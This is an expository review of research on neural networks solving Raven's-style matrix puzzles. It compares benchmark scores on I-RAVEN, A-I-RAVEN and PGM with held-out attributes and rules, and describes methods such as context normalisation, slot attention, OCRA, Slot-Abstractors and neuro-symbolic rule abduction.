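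A score from this test is also hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues used RAVEN's original answer options, so a network could learn to choose the option with the most common values and apply that shortcut to a new layout without learning any rule. The layouts also differ in difficulty, so a drop between two of them may only mean that the second is harder. When Małkiński and Mańdziuk trained DRNet on all seven layouts of I-RAVEN, the dataset with corrected options, it solved 99.3% of the centre puzzles but only 70.3% of those with a grid inside another shape.

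### How A-I-RAVEN holds out an attribute

To test reasoning more directly, Małkiński and Mańdziuk made A-I-RAVEN (Attributeless-I-RAVEN). In I-RAVEN, any of the four rules (constant, progression, arithmetic and distribution of three) can apply to any attribute. In A-I-RAVEN, one attribute follows the same rule in every training puzzle and one of the other three rules in every test puzzle.

Suppose the held-out attribute is colour and the layout has a single shape in the centre. In a training puzzle, the top row might have three white shapes, the middle row three black ones, and the bottom row two grey ones and an empty space for the answer. Size and type can follow any rule in training, but the shade never changes along a row. In a test puzzle, the shapes might get darker from left to right.

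| Regimes | In training | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| Four primary: colour, size, type or position | The held-out attribute is constant along each row | It follows any rule except constant |
| Three extended: colour and size, colour and type, or size and type | Both attributes are constant along each row | Both follow rules other than constant |
| Three extended: colour with a different training rule | Colour always follows progression, or always arithmetic, or always distribution of three | Colour follows any of the other three rules |

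The position regime also covers number, since adding shapes to a picture means filling new positions. Each regime is the same size as RAVEN.

### Retraining every network in the same way

Małkiński and Mańdziuk could not rely on published scores to compare networks because each team had chosen its own training settings, so they retrained 13 networks with the same training algorithm, learning-rate schedule and stopping rule, and with labels naming the rules. They did not tune the settings for individual networks or add altered copies of the puzzles to the training set. They trained each network three times from different random starting points. These are some of the results on ordinary I-RAVEN, with nothing held out.

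| Network | Published score | Average after retraining | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPCNet | 98.5% | 70.4% | 6.4 points |
| DRNet | 97.6% | 90.9% | 1.1 points |
| PredRNet | 96.5% | 88.8% | 1.8 points |
| STSN | 95.7% | 51.0% | 24.8 points |
| SCL | 95.0% | 83.4% | 2.5 points |
| RelBase | 91.1% | 89.6% | 0.6 points |
| MRNet | 83.5% | 86.7% | 2.3 points |

STSN, a network that splits each picture into objects, had the results that varied most between runs. Three runs scoring about 26%, 51% and 76% would give its average and standard deviation in the table. The table's figures come from Małkiński and Mańdziuk's paper introducing PoNG. Their A-I-RAVEN paper gives STSN 59.0% with a standard deviation of 18.5 points, the only I-RAVEN score that differs between the two papers. The two averages are compatible given this much variation.

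The retraining shows that many of the published scores depend on settings chosen for one network, and that rankings based on them are fragile. CPCNet had the highest published score of the 13 networks but came sixth after retraining. This doesn't show that the published scores were wrong.

PoNG scored 95.9% in the same setup, ahead of all 13 other networks. But its designers also chose the setup, and they trained PoNG with its own weights on the rule labels (25 and 5, for its two ways of naming the rules), while the other networks all used a weight of 1. Some of PoNG's lead may come from this.

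### Scores with one attribute held out

| Network | Nothing held out | Colour | Position | Size | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoNG | 95.9% | 80.3% | 79.3% | 73.5% | 59.4% |
| DRNet | 90.9% | 70.0% | 77.5% | 54.3% | 44.3% |
| SCL | 83.4% | 65.1% | 76.7% | 65.6% | 49.5% |
| PredRNet | 88.8% | 59.4% | 73.7% | 47.5% | 40.2% |
| MRNet | 86.7% | 33.6% | 62.6% | 20.6% | 19.4% |
| WReN | 18.4% | 16.9% | 17.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |

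All of these networks except WReN do well on puzzles of the kind they trained on, so most of the drop in test accuracy comes from the change in rules. With type held out, for example, SCL solves 95.9% of the validation puzzles and 49.5% of the test puzzles. But the test scores are still far above those on PGM, where PoNG gets 12.6% with shape colour held out.

The position scores overstate generalisation because four of the seven layouts have no positions to vary, so their test puzzles are of the same kind as the training puzzles. DRNet solves between 97% and 99% of the puzzles in those four layouts. In the three layouts that do test generalisation, it solves 41.8% of the puzzles in the 2 × 2 grid, 41.3% in the 3 × 3 grid and 65.4% in the grid inside another shape.

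PoNG's results give some evidence that its normalisation step helps with held-out attributes. Without it, PoNG does just as well on ordinary I-RAVEN, but its score falls by 6.9 points with size held out, 4.9 with colour held out and only 1.9 with type held out. This fits the idea that normalisation makes a row of small shapes resemble a row of large ones.

### Why the damage is smaller than on PGM

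One reason is that every attribute in an A-I-RAVEN puzzle follows a rule, so a network can still use the rules on the attributes that were not held out. In many of PGM's held-out shape-colour puzzles, the unfamiliar rule is the only one.

In the centre layout, the eight answer options are all the combinations of two types, two sizes and two colours. If colour is held out, a solver that applies the trained rules perfectly can find the right type and size, which leaves two options that differ only in colour. Guessing between them gives an average score of 50%, compared with 12.5% for guessing among all eight.

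The solver that ignores colour scores slightly higher in layouts with two parts. A puzzle with one shape on the left and one on the right has six attributes, and only three of them vary among the options. If the generator chooses those three uniformly at random, neither shape's colour varies in 20% of puzzles, one does in 60% and both do in 20%. The solver is then left with one, two or four options respectively, and scores 55% on average.

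The fair baseline for testing whether a network can apply a rule to the held-out attribute is therefore about 50%, not 12.5%. In the centre layout with colour held out, SCL scores 71.3%, DRNet 66.9% and PredRNet 52.9%. SCL and DRNet seem to make some use of the unfamiliar rule, and PredRNet very little. Across all layouts, PoNG scores well above the 50% to 55% range on colour and size but only just above it on type. DRNet, SCL and PredRNet score below 50% on type.

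MRNet scores 27.1% in the centre layout with colour held out, so it would do better if it ignored colour. It may have learned too well that colour stays the same along a row. The right answer in a test puzzle breaks that rule, so MRNet could rate that answer lower even though its type and size are right.

A-I-RAVEN's training puzzles should also prepare a network better than PGM's do. In PGM's held-out shape-colour regime, a network can ignore the shade of shapes throughout training. In A-I-RAVEN's colour regime, an option with the wrong shade is wrong even in training, because it breaks the constant rule. A network therefore has to detect the shade and compare it between pictures, and lacks only practice with shades that change.

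An experimenter could separate these two explanations by generating A-I-RAVEN puzzles whose answer options differ only in the held-out attribute. Scores should fall sharply if the trained rules account for most of the difference from PGM, and hold up better if practice in detecting the attribute accounts for most of it.

### Two attributes held out, or a different training rule

When two attributes are held out, the trained rules determine only one of the three attributes that vary in the centre layout. That leaves four options, so guessing among them gives a score of 25%. In the layouts with two single shapes, the same calculation as before gives 27.5%.

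| Network | Colour and size | Colour and type | Size and type |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoNG | 44.7% | 34.3% | 32.1% |
| SCL | 40.8% | 32.0% | 33.5% |
| DRNet | 38.3% | 29.5% | 31.6% |

Most of these scores are only a few points above what the trained rules alone would give. SCL solves 94% to 97% of the validation puzzles in these regimes, so it has learned the training puzzles thoroughly. Colour and size is the easiest pair for all three networks, which is consistent with the finding that type is the hardest single attribute.

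The remaining regimes hold out only colour but give it a different rule in training. PoNG scores 81.4% when that rule is progression, 70.0% with arithmetic and 81.3% with distribution of three, compared with 80.3% for constant. Progressions gave PoNG almost no gain, although they might be expected to help most because a network can't continue one without putting the shades in order. SCL's gain of 10.5 points from progressions has a standard deviation of 10.1 points between runs.

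### Learning a new kind of picture from fewer examples

Small training sets can also be used to test a weaker form of generalisation, by measuring how much practice a network needs on the new puzzles. For this, Małkiński and Mańdziuk made I-RAVEN-Mesh, which draws one to twelve lines over each I-RAVEN picture. The lines run along the edges of a 2 × 2 grid, and either their number or their position follows one of the four usual rules. At least one wrong option differs from the right one only in its lines, so a solver that ignores the lines can't score above 50%.

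Some networks trained only on Mesh puzzles, while others trained on I-RAVEN first. The table compares them after training on 656 Mesh puzzles, one sixty-fourth of the training set, and after training on all 42,000.

| Network | 656 puzzles, Mesh only | 656 puzzles, I-RAVEN first | 42,000 puzzles, Mesh only | 42,000 puzzles, I-RAVEN first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRNet | 26.1% | 76.7% | 83.9% | 92.9% |
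| SCL | 38.8% | 73.6% | 80.9% | 86.8% |
| PredRNet | 35.5% | 58.9% | 59.2% | 79.7% |
| RelBase | 41.6% | 52.9% | 84.9% | 91.6% |
| MRNet | 51.1% | 39.0% | 79.5% | 71.2% |

DRNet's 76.7% is too high for a network that ignores the lines, so it must have learned something about them from a few hundred puzzles. After training on I-RAVEN, it needed only 2,625 Mesh puzzles to reach 86.0%, a higher score than it reached when trained from scratch on all 42,000. Part of this reduction in training data is unsurprising, because the shapes in the Mesh puzzles follow rules the network had already been trained on. But earlier training lowered MRNet's score at every size of training set.

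### Removing a rule from training

In A-I-RAVEN, every rule appears in training on some attribute. Li (2025), in *A Study of Rule Omission in Raven's Progressive Matrices*, removed some rules from training altogether. One version of I-RAVEN's training set had no puzzles with a progression rule, and another had none with a progression or arithmetic rule. Li then tested the networks separately on the trained rules and the missing ones.

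Two of the networks, CoPINet and the Dual-Contrast Network, took the pictures as input. The third, a transformer, received a text description of each picture, with numbers for the type, size, shade and angle of every shape. It generated a description of the missing picture, which Li compared with the answer options.

| Network | No progression: trained rules | No progression: missing rule | No progression or arithmetic: trained rules | No progression or arithmetic: missing rules |
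|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer on text | 92.6% | 47.0% | 93.4% | 31.5% |
| Dual-Contrast Network | 56.9% | 36.4% | 77.4% | 23.9% |
| CoPINet | 58.5% | 30.3% | 72.8% | 16.1% |

The transformer's results are the most informative because it received exact values instead of pictures, so misperception can't explain why it lost at least half of its accuracy on the rules left out of training. However, the numbers in its input are only symbols, and nothing in them indicates that size 4 comes between sizes 3 and 5. The network has to learn the order from puzzles in which the order matters. Without progression and arithmetic, the remaining rules are constant and distribution of three, and the missing value under either rule already appears elsewhere in the grid. A network can solve such puzzles by matching and copying values, but this doesn't prepare it for a progression that ends in a value the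 grid doesn't contain.

This may also be why CoPINet and the Dual-Contrast Network did better on the trained rules when Li removed two rules instead of one. Li's explanation is that with fewer rules, the puzzles left to learn are simpler.

The transformer's partial successes are easy to overrate. In the centre layout, when progressions were left out of training, it got 96.9% of the symbols in its descriptions right but chose the correct option only 45.3% of the time. Options often differ in a single value, so one wrong symbol can lead to the wrong choice. Li's description also doesn't make clear whether every attribute in a test puzzle followed a rule left out of training. If some followed trained rules, those rules would have narrowed the options, and the scores would overstate how well the networks handled the missing rules.

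### One rule at a time, with people for comparison

Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning*, avoided this problem with puzzles that can't be solved using familiar rules. Each puzzle in their dataset, SimplifiedRPM, shows a sample row of three pictures and two more rows, and the solver has to pick which of the two follows the same rule as the sample. Every row follows exactly one rule, so if the shapes in the sample are all triangles, their size, shade and number don't follow any rule. Random guessing scores 50% on average.

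Applying ten relations to four attributes (shape, size, shade, and number or position) gives 40 rules. The relations are constant, four progressions with different steps, addition, subtraction, AND, OR and XOR. The team held out five rules at a time and trained networks to name the rule of a single row, using 10,000 rows for each of the other 35 rules. To test a network on the held-out rules, they compared the lists of numbers it produced for each row, and counted a puzzle as solved if the correct row's list was closer to the sample row's list than the wrong row's list was. They repeated this with 15 different sets of held-out rules.

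All four networks tested beat chance. SCL did best, followed by a vision transformer, with WReN and ResNet-50 behind. Arithmetic was the hardest relation to transfer for every network except SCL, although all four identified trained arithmetic rules more accurately than trained logical ones. They had learned the arithmetic rules well, but only on particular attributes.

The team also gave 130 of these puzzles to 25 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person did three practice puzzles with explanations, then solved 60 without feedback or a time limit. The puzzles covered 13 pairs of rules, and error rates varied widely from pair to pair.

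| Rule of the sample row | Rule of the wrong row | People's errors | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number falls by one | AND on shape | 11% | 10.3 seconds |
| Number rises by one | Constant number | 14% | 7.2 seconds |
| XOR on shape | AND on position | 20% | 18.6 seconds |
| AND on shape | XOR on shape | 47% | 17.8 seconds |
| XOR on position | Subtraction of number | 51% | 14.7 seconds |

People chose the wrong row 27.0% of the time on average. SCL, trained without the rules in question, did so 26.8% of the time on the same puzzles. SCL also tended to fail on the pairs that people found hard. The rank correlation between their errors was 0.62, and the correlation between SCL's errors and people's response times was 0.90. The errors of ResNet-50 and the vision transformer did not correlate significantly with people's errors. Shang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.67 for WReN,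 which tended to do worst on the pairs people found easiest.

This is good evidence that SCL and people find similar puzzles difficult, but it rests on only 13 pairs of rules. It also doesn't show that the two learn in similar ways, since SCL had trained on 350,000 labelled rows. Shang and colleagues note that people may have seen similar rules in everyday life, and suggest testing people on relations they are unlikely to have come across.

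### What happens to an unseen rule inside a network

The rest of the study looks at how a network can separate two rules when it has trained on neither. If we treat each row's list of numbers as a point in space, all the rows that follow one rule form a cloud of points. A network solves a puzzle when two points from the same cloud are closer together than points from different clouds. The team predicts the error rate from the shape of the clouds:

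error = H(SNR), where SNR = (signal + size difference) / √(1/D + overlap)

The signal is the squared distance between the centres of the two clouds, relative to the spread of the sample rule's cloud. The size difference is positive if the other cloud is more spread out. D is roughly the number of directions in which the sample rule's cloud spreads, and the overlap measures how far the clouds spread along the line between their centres. H(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x, so the predicted error rate is 50% at an SNR of 0 and 16% at an SNR of 1. The predictions closely matched the measured errors in all four networks.

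The clouds for the 35 trained rules lie mostly within 35 directions of the space. As training continues, the clouds for the unseen rules move into the same directions. In effect, the network represents a new rule using the features it developed to distinguish the old ones. This pushes the centres of the clouds further apart, which reduces errors, but it also flattens the clouds, which increases errors.

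Shang and colleagues present this compression as a general feature of such networks, but it is much clearer in SCL than in the others. The correlation between the signal and how closely the unseen rules align with the trained directions is 0.90 in SCL, 0.38 in the vision transformer and 0.01 in ResNet-50. If networks trained on PGM compress in the same way, those that never needed shape colour to solve their training puzzles would have no directions in which to represent a rule about it.

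The team also trained SCL to increase the SNR directly. It then chose the wrong row 16.2% of the time, which was not statistically distinguishable from its error rate after ordinary training. This 84% accuracy is closer than it looks to SCL's 23.0% on held-out triples, the nearest equivalent in PGM, because a PGM puzzle has seven wrong options. If SCL had an 84% chance of rejecting each one independently, it would choose the right answer only about 29% of the time.

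## Networks with objects, relations or rules built in

The networks described so far had to learn almost everything from their training puzzles, including that a picture contains separate objects and that one object can match another. Some researchers build part of this knowledge into the network so that it can generalise further from fewer examples. The more knowledge they build in, the weaker a high score is as evidence of what the network learned.

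### Normalising across the pictures of one problem

A network that has learned progressions over the sizes 1, 2 and 3 may fail on 11, 12 and 13 because it has never processed such large values, although the steps are the same. Webb, Dulberg and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Representations that Support Extrapolation*, proposed a simple remedy called temporal context normalisation. An image encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers. The method then rescales each number relative to the numbers at the same place in the lists for the problem's other pictures:

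normalised value = γ × (value − mean) / standard deviation + β

The mean and standard deviation are computed over the pictures in that one problem. The network learns γ and β, which start at 1 and 0. Here is the calculation for four sequences of three sizes, with γ and β at their starting values.

| Sizes | Mean | Standard deviation | Normalised sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 0.82 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
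| 11, 12, 13 | 12 | 0.82 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 11, 12, 15 | 12.67 | 1.70 | −0.98, −0.39, 1.37 |
| 10, 20, 30 | 20 | 8.16 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |

After normalisation, the later layers receive the same numbers for 11, 12, 13 as for 1, 2, 3, so what they learn about small sizes applies to large ones. A sequence with a wrong ending, such as 11, 12, 15, still produces different numbers. Normalisation also discards step size, so 10, 20, 30 comes out the same as 1, 2, 3. If the step matters, the normalisation has to cover several rows at once so that their steps can be compared.

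Webb and colleagues tested this on analogies of the form "A is to B as C is to D". Each picture shows one green square, and the four pictures differ in the square's size, brightness, or horizontal or vertical position. The solver picks D from seven options, so chance accuracy is 14.3%. Each property has 42 levels, which the team divided into six regions of seven. They trained networks only on region 1, which has small, dim squares towards the top left, and tested them on increasingly distant regions. For comparison, they tried batch normalisation, a standard method that rescales each number relative to other problems processed at the same time.

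| Region | Normalised within each problem | Batch normalisation | No normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training) | 99.1% | 99.5% | 94.8% |
| 2 | 77.0% | 29.0% | 23.9% |
| 4 | 72.5% | 28.0% | 19.1% |
| 6 | 61.6% | 30.8% | 16.7% |

All three networks solve the familiar problems, but only the first extrapolates, and it still loses 22 points on the nearest new region. Normalisation works perfectly in the table of sizes because its entries are exact numbers. The real network normalises the encoder's output, and an encoder trained on small squares may not respond evenly to large ones. Webb and colleagues found that training with normalisation also improved perception, because the encoder learned to represent the properties in an orderly way that carried over to new regions. PGM's pictures are much harder to perceive than these, which may be why PoNG still failed on PGM's extrapolation regime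 despite a similar step.

The method depends on knowing which pictures belong together. When the team normalised over blocks of five pictures instead of the four in each problem, accuracy fell to 55.3% on the training region and 41.5% on the next. In the visual analogy dataset of Hill and colleagues, normalising the top and bottom rows separately raised extrapolation accuracy from 62% to 74.2%, compared with 67.6% when normalising over the whole problem. The best extrapolation score from later, more elaborate networks on this dataset is also 74.2%.

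### A controller that never receives the pictures

Normalisation removes only the absolute level of a value. A relational bottleneck removes more, giving the later layers only information about how objects compare, such as whether two of them match. A rule learned from triangles and circles should then apply to any other shapes, because the later layers never received the shapes themselves.

An early network of this kind is the Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN). In *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory*, Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020) tested it on four tasks, now called the Abstract Reasoning Tasks, that use 100 Unicode characters as objects.

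| Task | What the solver has to do | Chance | Training problems with five characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same or different | Decide whether two characters are the same | 50% | 40 |
| Matching relations | Given a pair that is the same or different, choose the other pair with that relation | 50% | 480 |
| Distribution of three | Complete a row with the three characters of the row above | 25% | 360 |
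| Identity rules | Complete a row with the pattern of the row above (ABA, ABB or AAA) | 25% | 8,640 |

In the hardest version, the network trains on problems made from the fewest possible characters and is tested on characters that did not appear in training. With five characters, the first task has only 25 possible pairs. The 40 training problems repeat some pairs so that "same" and "different" are equally common.

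ESBN has two parts that communicate only through a memory. An encoder turns each picture into an embedding, and a controller, which is a small recurrent network, writes its own label for each picture. The memory stores each embedding with its label. When a new picture arrives, the memory compares the new embedding with the stored ones and gives the controller only the label of the best match and a number for how good the match is.

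In the pattern ABA, the controller writes label 1 for the first character and label 2 for the second. The third character matches the first, so the memory returns label 1 with a high match score. The controller would receive the same signals for any two characters in this pattern, so it can't base its answer on their shapes.

ESBN scored at least 95% on all four tasks, even with the smallest training sets. For the same-or-different task, four training problems built from two characters were enough. A transformer and several other networks matched it on some of the easier versions but not on the hardest ones, although they all used the same normalisation. ESBN also generalised about as well when the team replaced its encoder's trained layers with a fixed random transformation. For the rule to work, the encoder only has to give equal characters equal embeddings and different characters different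 ones.

ESBN had a large advantage, though, because each picture contained a single character, already cut out, and the pictures came in a fixed order. A panel in a real matrix puzzle can hold many shapes, which have to be separated first.

### How slot attention separates objects

Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, introduced a way for a network to pick out the objects in a picture without being given their locations. A convolutional network first produces a list of features for each location in the picture. A fixed number of "slots", which are lists of numbers with random starting values, then compete for the locations over several rounds.

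In each round, every location receives a match score with every slot, and the softmax formula turns its scores into shares that add up to one. If a location matches slot 1 with a score of 2 and slot 2 with a score of 0, slot 1 gets 88% of it and slot 2 gets 12%. Each slot then updates its numbers using an average of the locations, weighted by its shares. Slot 1 becomes more like that location and its neighbours on the same object, so it is likely to get larger shares of them in the next round. After about three rounds, each slot usually covers one object.

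The network is trained only on the pictures, without labels. A decoder redraws each picture from the slots, and training penalises differences from the original. Using each slot to describe one whole object is an efficient way to do this, so the network tends to divide the picture into objects.

### OCRA and its successors

*Systematic Visual Reasoning through Object-Centric Relational Abstraction* (Webb, Mondal and Cohen, 2023) presents OCRA, a model that combines slot attention with a relational bottleneck. For each slot, OCRA computes one list of numbers for the object's appearance and another for its position. It then compares every pair of objects by taking the dot product of their appearance lists, multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results.

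Suppose the list for a triangle is (1, 0) and the list for a circle is (0, 1). Multiplying the matching entries of two lists and adding the results gives 1 for two triangles and 0 for a triangle and a circle. A star that never appeared in training might get the list (0.6, 0.8), and two stars also give 1, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. For each pair, OCRA passes this single number and the positions of the two objects to a transformer that looks for patterns among the comparisons. Without the positions, the comparisons would show that two objects match but not which two.

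The OCRA paper also showed how much ESBN relied on tidy inputs. When all of a problem's characters were placed in one picture, each moved by up to five pixels, and ESBN was given the slots extracted from it, ESBN scored at chance on three of the four tasks. Slots come out in a random order, and ESBN has no record of their positions.

OCRA can't handle several rules at once, and its memory use rises steeply with the number of objects. A PGM puzzle can need 144 slots, or more than 20,000 pairs, and OCRA did not fit on a graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory even with one puzzle at a time. *Slot Abstractors* (Mondal, Cohen and Webb, 2024) replaced OCRA's list of pairs with a modified transformer. In an ordinary transformer, each object collects information from the others, including their appearance, weighted by how well they match. In the Slot-Abstractor, appearance only determines the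 weights. The information collected starts out as position information, so the network learns which places hold matching objects but not what the objects look like. It uses several sets of weights in parallel, which allows it to track several rules.

*Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci, 2026) presents SLOT-DWN, which replaces most of this arithmetic with yes-or-no tests. SLOT-DWN discards empty slots, sorts the rest into reading order, and turns each number into five bits by comparing it with five thresholds. With thresholds of 1 to 5, for example, 3.4 becomes 11100 and 2.5 becomes 11000, so similar numbers differ in few bits. Small look-up tables then compare the matching bits of every pair of objects, and further tables combine the results. An answer option's score is the number of ones in the final output.

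### Training on five characters, testing on 95

The table shows scores on the Abstract Reasoning Tasks after training on five characters and testing on the other 95, with all of a problem's characters in one picture. The second network in the table has the same design as STSN (Slot Transformer Scoring Network), which feeds slots straight into a transformer without a relational bottleneck.

| Network | Same or different | Matching relations | Distribution of three | Identity rules |
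|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.6% | 49.9% | 50.1% | 54.8% |
| Slots and transformer (STSN's design) | 68.5% | 74.0% | 60.6% | 78.3% |
| OCRA (2023) | 88.0% | 85.3% | 86.4% | 92.8% |
| Slot-Abstractor (2024) | 96.4% | 91.6% | 95.2% | 96.4% |
| SLOT-DWN (2026) | 98.6% | 88.5% | 84.4% | 91.5% |

On matching relations, ResNet-50 does no better than guessing. SLOT-DWN does best on same or different, and the Slot-Abstractor does best on the other three tasks. Eren and colleagues compare SLOT-DWN with OCRA here but leave out the Slot-Abstractor, which makes SLOT-DWN look more competitive than it is. SLOT-DWN's advantage is that it needs almost no arithmetic once the slots have been computed. It also does better than OCRA when the training data is even less varied, scoring 85.3% on same or different with only two training characters, against OCRA's 66.5%.

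OCRA beats ResNet-50 by 35 points on matching relations, but the two differ in several ways. STSN's design uses the same object finder as OCRA, so OCRA's 11-point lead over it better measures what the bottleneck adds. On distribution of three, that lead is 26 points. When the OCRA team kept the pairs but had an ordinary small network compare them, which could pass on details of appearance, the score on matching relations fell from 85.3% to 63.6%.

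### What the object finder had already learned

OCRA learned from more than five objects, because the team first trained its slot attention, the part that finds objects, on 180,000 pictures, each with several randomly placed Unicode characters. These pictures excluded characters identical or very similar to the 100 in the test. The team then froze the slot attention and trained the rest of the network on the reasoning tasks. The Slot-Abstractor and SLOT-DWN used the same pre-trained slot attention on these tasks.

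Without the earlier training, OCRA's score fell from 85.3% to 58.7% on matching relations and from 92.8% to 53.5% on identity rules, which is slightly below ResNet-50. The network could learn the rule from five characters only if it could already find and describe characters in general.

Webb and colleagues defend the pre-training by arguing that people don't relearn how to see for every new task. This is reasonable, because the pre-training taught the network to redraw pictures, gave it no examples of the rules and included none of the 95 test characters. But ResNet-50 had no such pre-training, so its low scores can't show that a network without built-in objects needs more data than one that has them. A fair test would first train ResNet-50 on the same 180,000 pictures.

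The test characters were also new, but not very different in kind from the pre-training ones. Kolner, Ortner and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, cite tests by Puebla and Bowers in which networks that combine slots with a relational bottleneck struggled to apply learned rules to unfamiliar kinds of object. They attribute this to slot attention, which groups similar parts of a picture but doesn't reliably represent how the parts of one object are arranged. Kolner and colleagues' own network doesn't use slots. It moves a small window from one conspicuous spot to the next and records the content of each spot separately from its location.

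The four tasks also leave out much of what makes matrix puzzles hard. A solver can do all of them by detecting which characters are the same, and none involves order or arithmetic.

### Slot-Abstractors on PGM

PGM contains both kinds of rule. Mondal and colleagues trained the Slot-Abstractor once on each regime, without rule labels. The right-hand column gives the best score among the six networks compared earlier, from WReN to PoNG.

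| Regime | Slot-Abstractor | Best of the six other networks |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 91.5% | 99.1% |
| Interpolation | 91.6% | 83.8% |
| Held-out triple pairs | 78.3% | 97.7% |
| Held-out attribute pairs | 63.3% | 93.7% |
| Extrapolation | 39.3% | 22.2% |
| Held-out triples | 20.4% | 48.8% |
| Held-out line-type | 16.7% | 30.1% |
| Held-out shape-colour | 14.3% | 16.9% |

The Slot-Abstractor leads on the two regimes with new values and trails on the rest, roughly as one would expect from a relational bottleneck. If the later layers receive only comparisons, a new size or shade matters less. But the network still has to learn which features to compare, and the shape-colour regime does not train it to compare the shades of shapes.

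Some of the gain on extrapolation may instead come from pre-training the object finder on neutral pictures, which include the new values. STSN, which starts from a pre-trained object finder of the same kind in the neutral regime, scores 20.4% on extrapolation. If it had the same start on extrapolation, then pre-training on the new values isn't enough, and much of the gain comes from the bottleneck. Even so, 39.3% is far from solving the problem, and Mondal and colleagues expect that people would do much better.

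Trained on 240,000 puzzles, a fifth of the neutral training set, the Slot-Abstractor scored 71.3% and STSN 53.4%. With the full set, STSN did better, reaching 98.2%. The Slot-Abstractor's built-in restriction helps when data is scarce, but a less restricted network can make better use of a million examples. STSN's results are less dependable than these scores suggest, since they varied widely between runs when Małkiński and Mańdziuk retrained it on I-RAVEN.

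### Matrix puzzles with unseen shapes

Mańdziuk and Żychowski introduced DeepIQ, which has a separate small network for each attribute, in 2019. They trained it on puzzles with one set of shapes and tested it on puzzles with another. Eren and colleagues adopted this design for a dataset they call relational matrices. Each panel of a 3 × 3 grid holds one object, and one to three rules govern its shape, size, shade or rotation along rows, columns or diagonals. The training shapes are simple figures such as rectangles, triangles and ellipses, and the new shapes include stars and playing-card suits. The training set has 5,000 puzzles for each number of rules. The 150,000 pictures used to pre-train the object finder contain only the training shapes.

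| Network | One rule: trained shapes | One rule: new shapes | Three rules: trained shapes | Three rules: new shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepIQ | 73.3% | 70.2% | 76.0% | 73.2% |
| OCRA | 98.3% | 87.5% | 84.8% | 76.9% |
| Slot-Abstractor | 99.5% | 92.3% | 88.3% | 78.3% |
| SLOT-DWN | 94.4% | 83.8% | 80.3% | 70.4% |

The Slot-Abstractor does best throughout. DeepIQ loses only about three points on new shapes, far less than the others, but its score on the shapes used in training is much lower. On puzzles with three rules, DeepIQ does better on new shapes than SLOT-DWN. This may be because it has a separate network for each attribute, so an unfamiliar shape need not affect the network that handles shade.

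Testing on new shapes is milder than holding out a rule or an attribute, because shape is only one of the four attributes and a solver can follow a rule about size or shade without recognising the shape. The drop of 7 to 11 points for the three slot-based networks with one rule therefore suggests that new shapes also disturb their perception of the other attributes. Eren and colleagues found some evidence for this in SLOT-DWN. Using the network's encoded slots, a simple classifier could identify which attribute followed the rule in 79.3% of puzzles with trained shapes, but only 70.6% with new ones. Nearly all the loss was on shape and rotation, and the classifier still identified rules on size and shade almost perfectly.

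### Inferring a rule by calculation

Another group of systems uses a neural network only to read the pictures and handles the rules by explicit calculation. The network estimates the value of every attribute in every panel. The system then looks for the rule that best explains the complete rows, a step called abduction, and applies this rule to the last row to predict the missing panel.

Hersche, Camposampiero and colleagues, in *Towards Learning to Reason*, give an example from I-RAVEN in which the shades of the shapes, numbered from 0 upwards, are:

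| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Middle row | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bottom row | 8 | 7 | ? |

The system tries each of I-RAVEN's rules in turn. The constant rule fails because 8 and 2 differ. Progression fails because the shade falls by six and then rises by four. Distribution of three fails because the two complete rows contain different shades. Addition works in the middle row, where 1 + 0 = 1, but not in the top row, where 8 + 2 = 10 rather than 6. Subtraction works in both, since 8 − 2 = 6 and 1 − 0 = 1. Applying it to the bottom row gives 8 − 7 = 1, so the missing shape has shade 1. The system does the same for type and size, then picks the option that matches all three predictions.

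A perception network's outputs are rarely certain, so these systems can work with probabilities. Suppose the network gives the top-left shade a 90% chance of being 8 and a 10% chance of being 7, and gives the other shades in the top two rows 100% probabilities. Subtraction then has a 90% chance of holding in the top row and a 100% chance in the middle row, so it scores 0.9 overall. Every other rule scores 0, because none fits whether the top-left shade is 8 or 7. If the network also gives the middle shade of the bottom row an 80% chance of being 7 and a 20% chance of being 6, the prediction is shade 1 with 80% probability and shade 2 with 20%.

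The systems differ mainly in where the rules come from and how they calculate. Eren and colleagues describe three. PrAE (2021), from several members of the RAVEN team, applies explicit logic to the estimated probabilities and needs training puzzles labelled with their rules. ALANS (2022), from largely the same team, does not need these labels and works out an algebraic rule for each puzzle as it solves it. The neuro-vector-symbolic architecture (2023) reduces the computation needed by encoding values as long lists of numbers, called vectors.

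Xu, Vaidya and colleagues (2023), in *Abstract Visual Reasoning*, solve the puzzles with polynomial algebra. Four object detectors identify the type, size, colour and position of each shape, and the system counts the shapes. It writes each panel as a set of products, such as two × left × square × black × medium, then searches for factors that the panels in a row share. It scored 93.2% on I-RAVEN and can also generate an answer without seeing the options. Xu and colleagues trained only the detectors, and they compare the system to a gifted child who solves the puzzles without practice.

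### Rules written in and rules learned

Eren and colleagues object that the vocabulary of such systems is "typically declared rather than discovered". The designers usually list the attributes, the rules or both, and some systems also need labels that exist only for generated datasets. For example, Xu and colleagues gave their system the attributes, the order of each attribute's values, addition and subtraction, and four procedures for finding patterns.

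Built-in rules change what a generalisation test measures. If a designer writes in progression and applies it to every attribute, removing colour progressions from the training set has no effect on the reasoning part, because it doesn't learn the rule from examples. A high score would then show that the perception network can read colours and that the designer anticipated the rule. A system with only I-RAVEN's four rules built in also can't solve a puzzle that needs a fifth. Wang and Su found items in Raven's Advanced test whose transformations their generator lacked, so a list of rules that covers generated puzzles may well not cover the original test.

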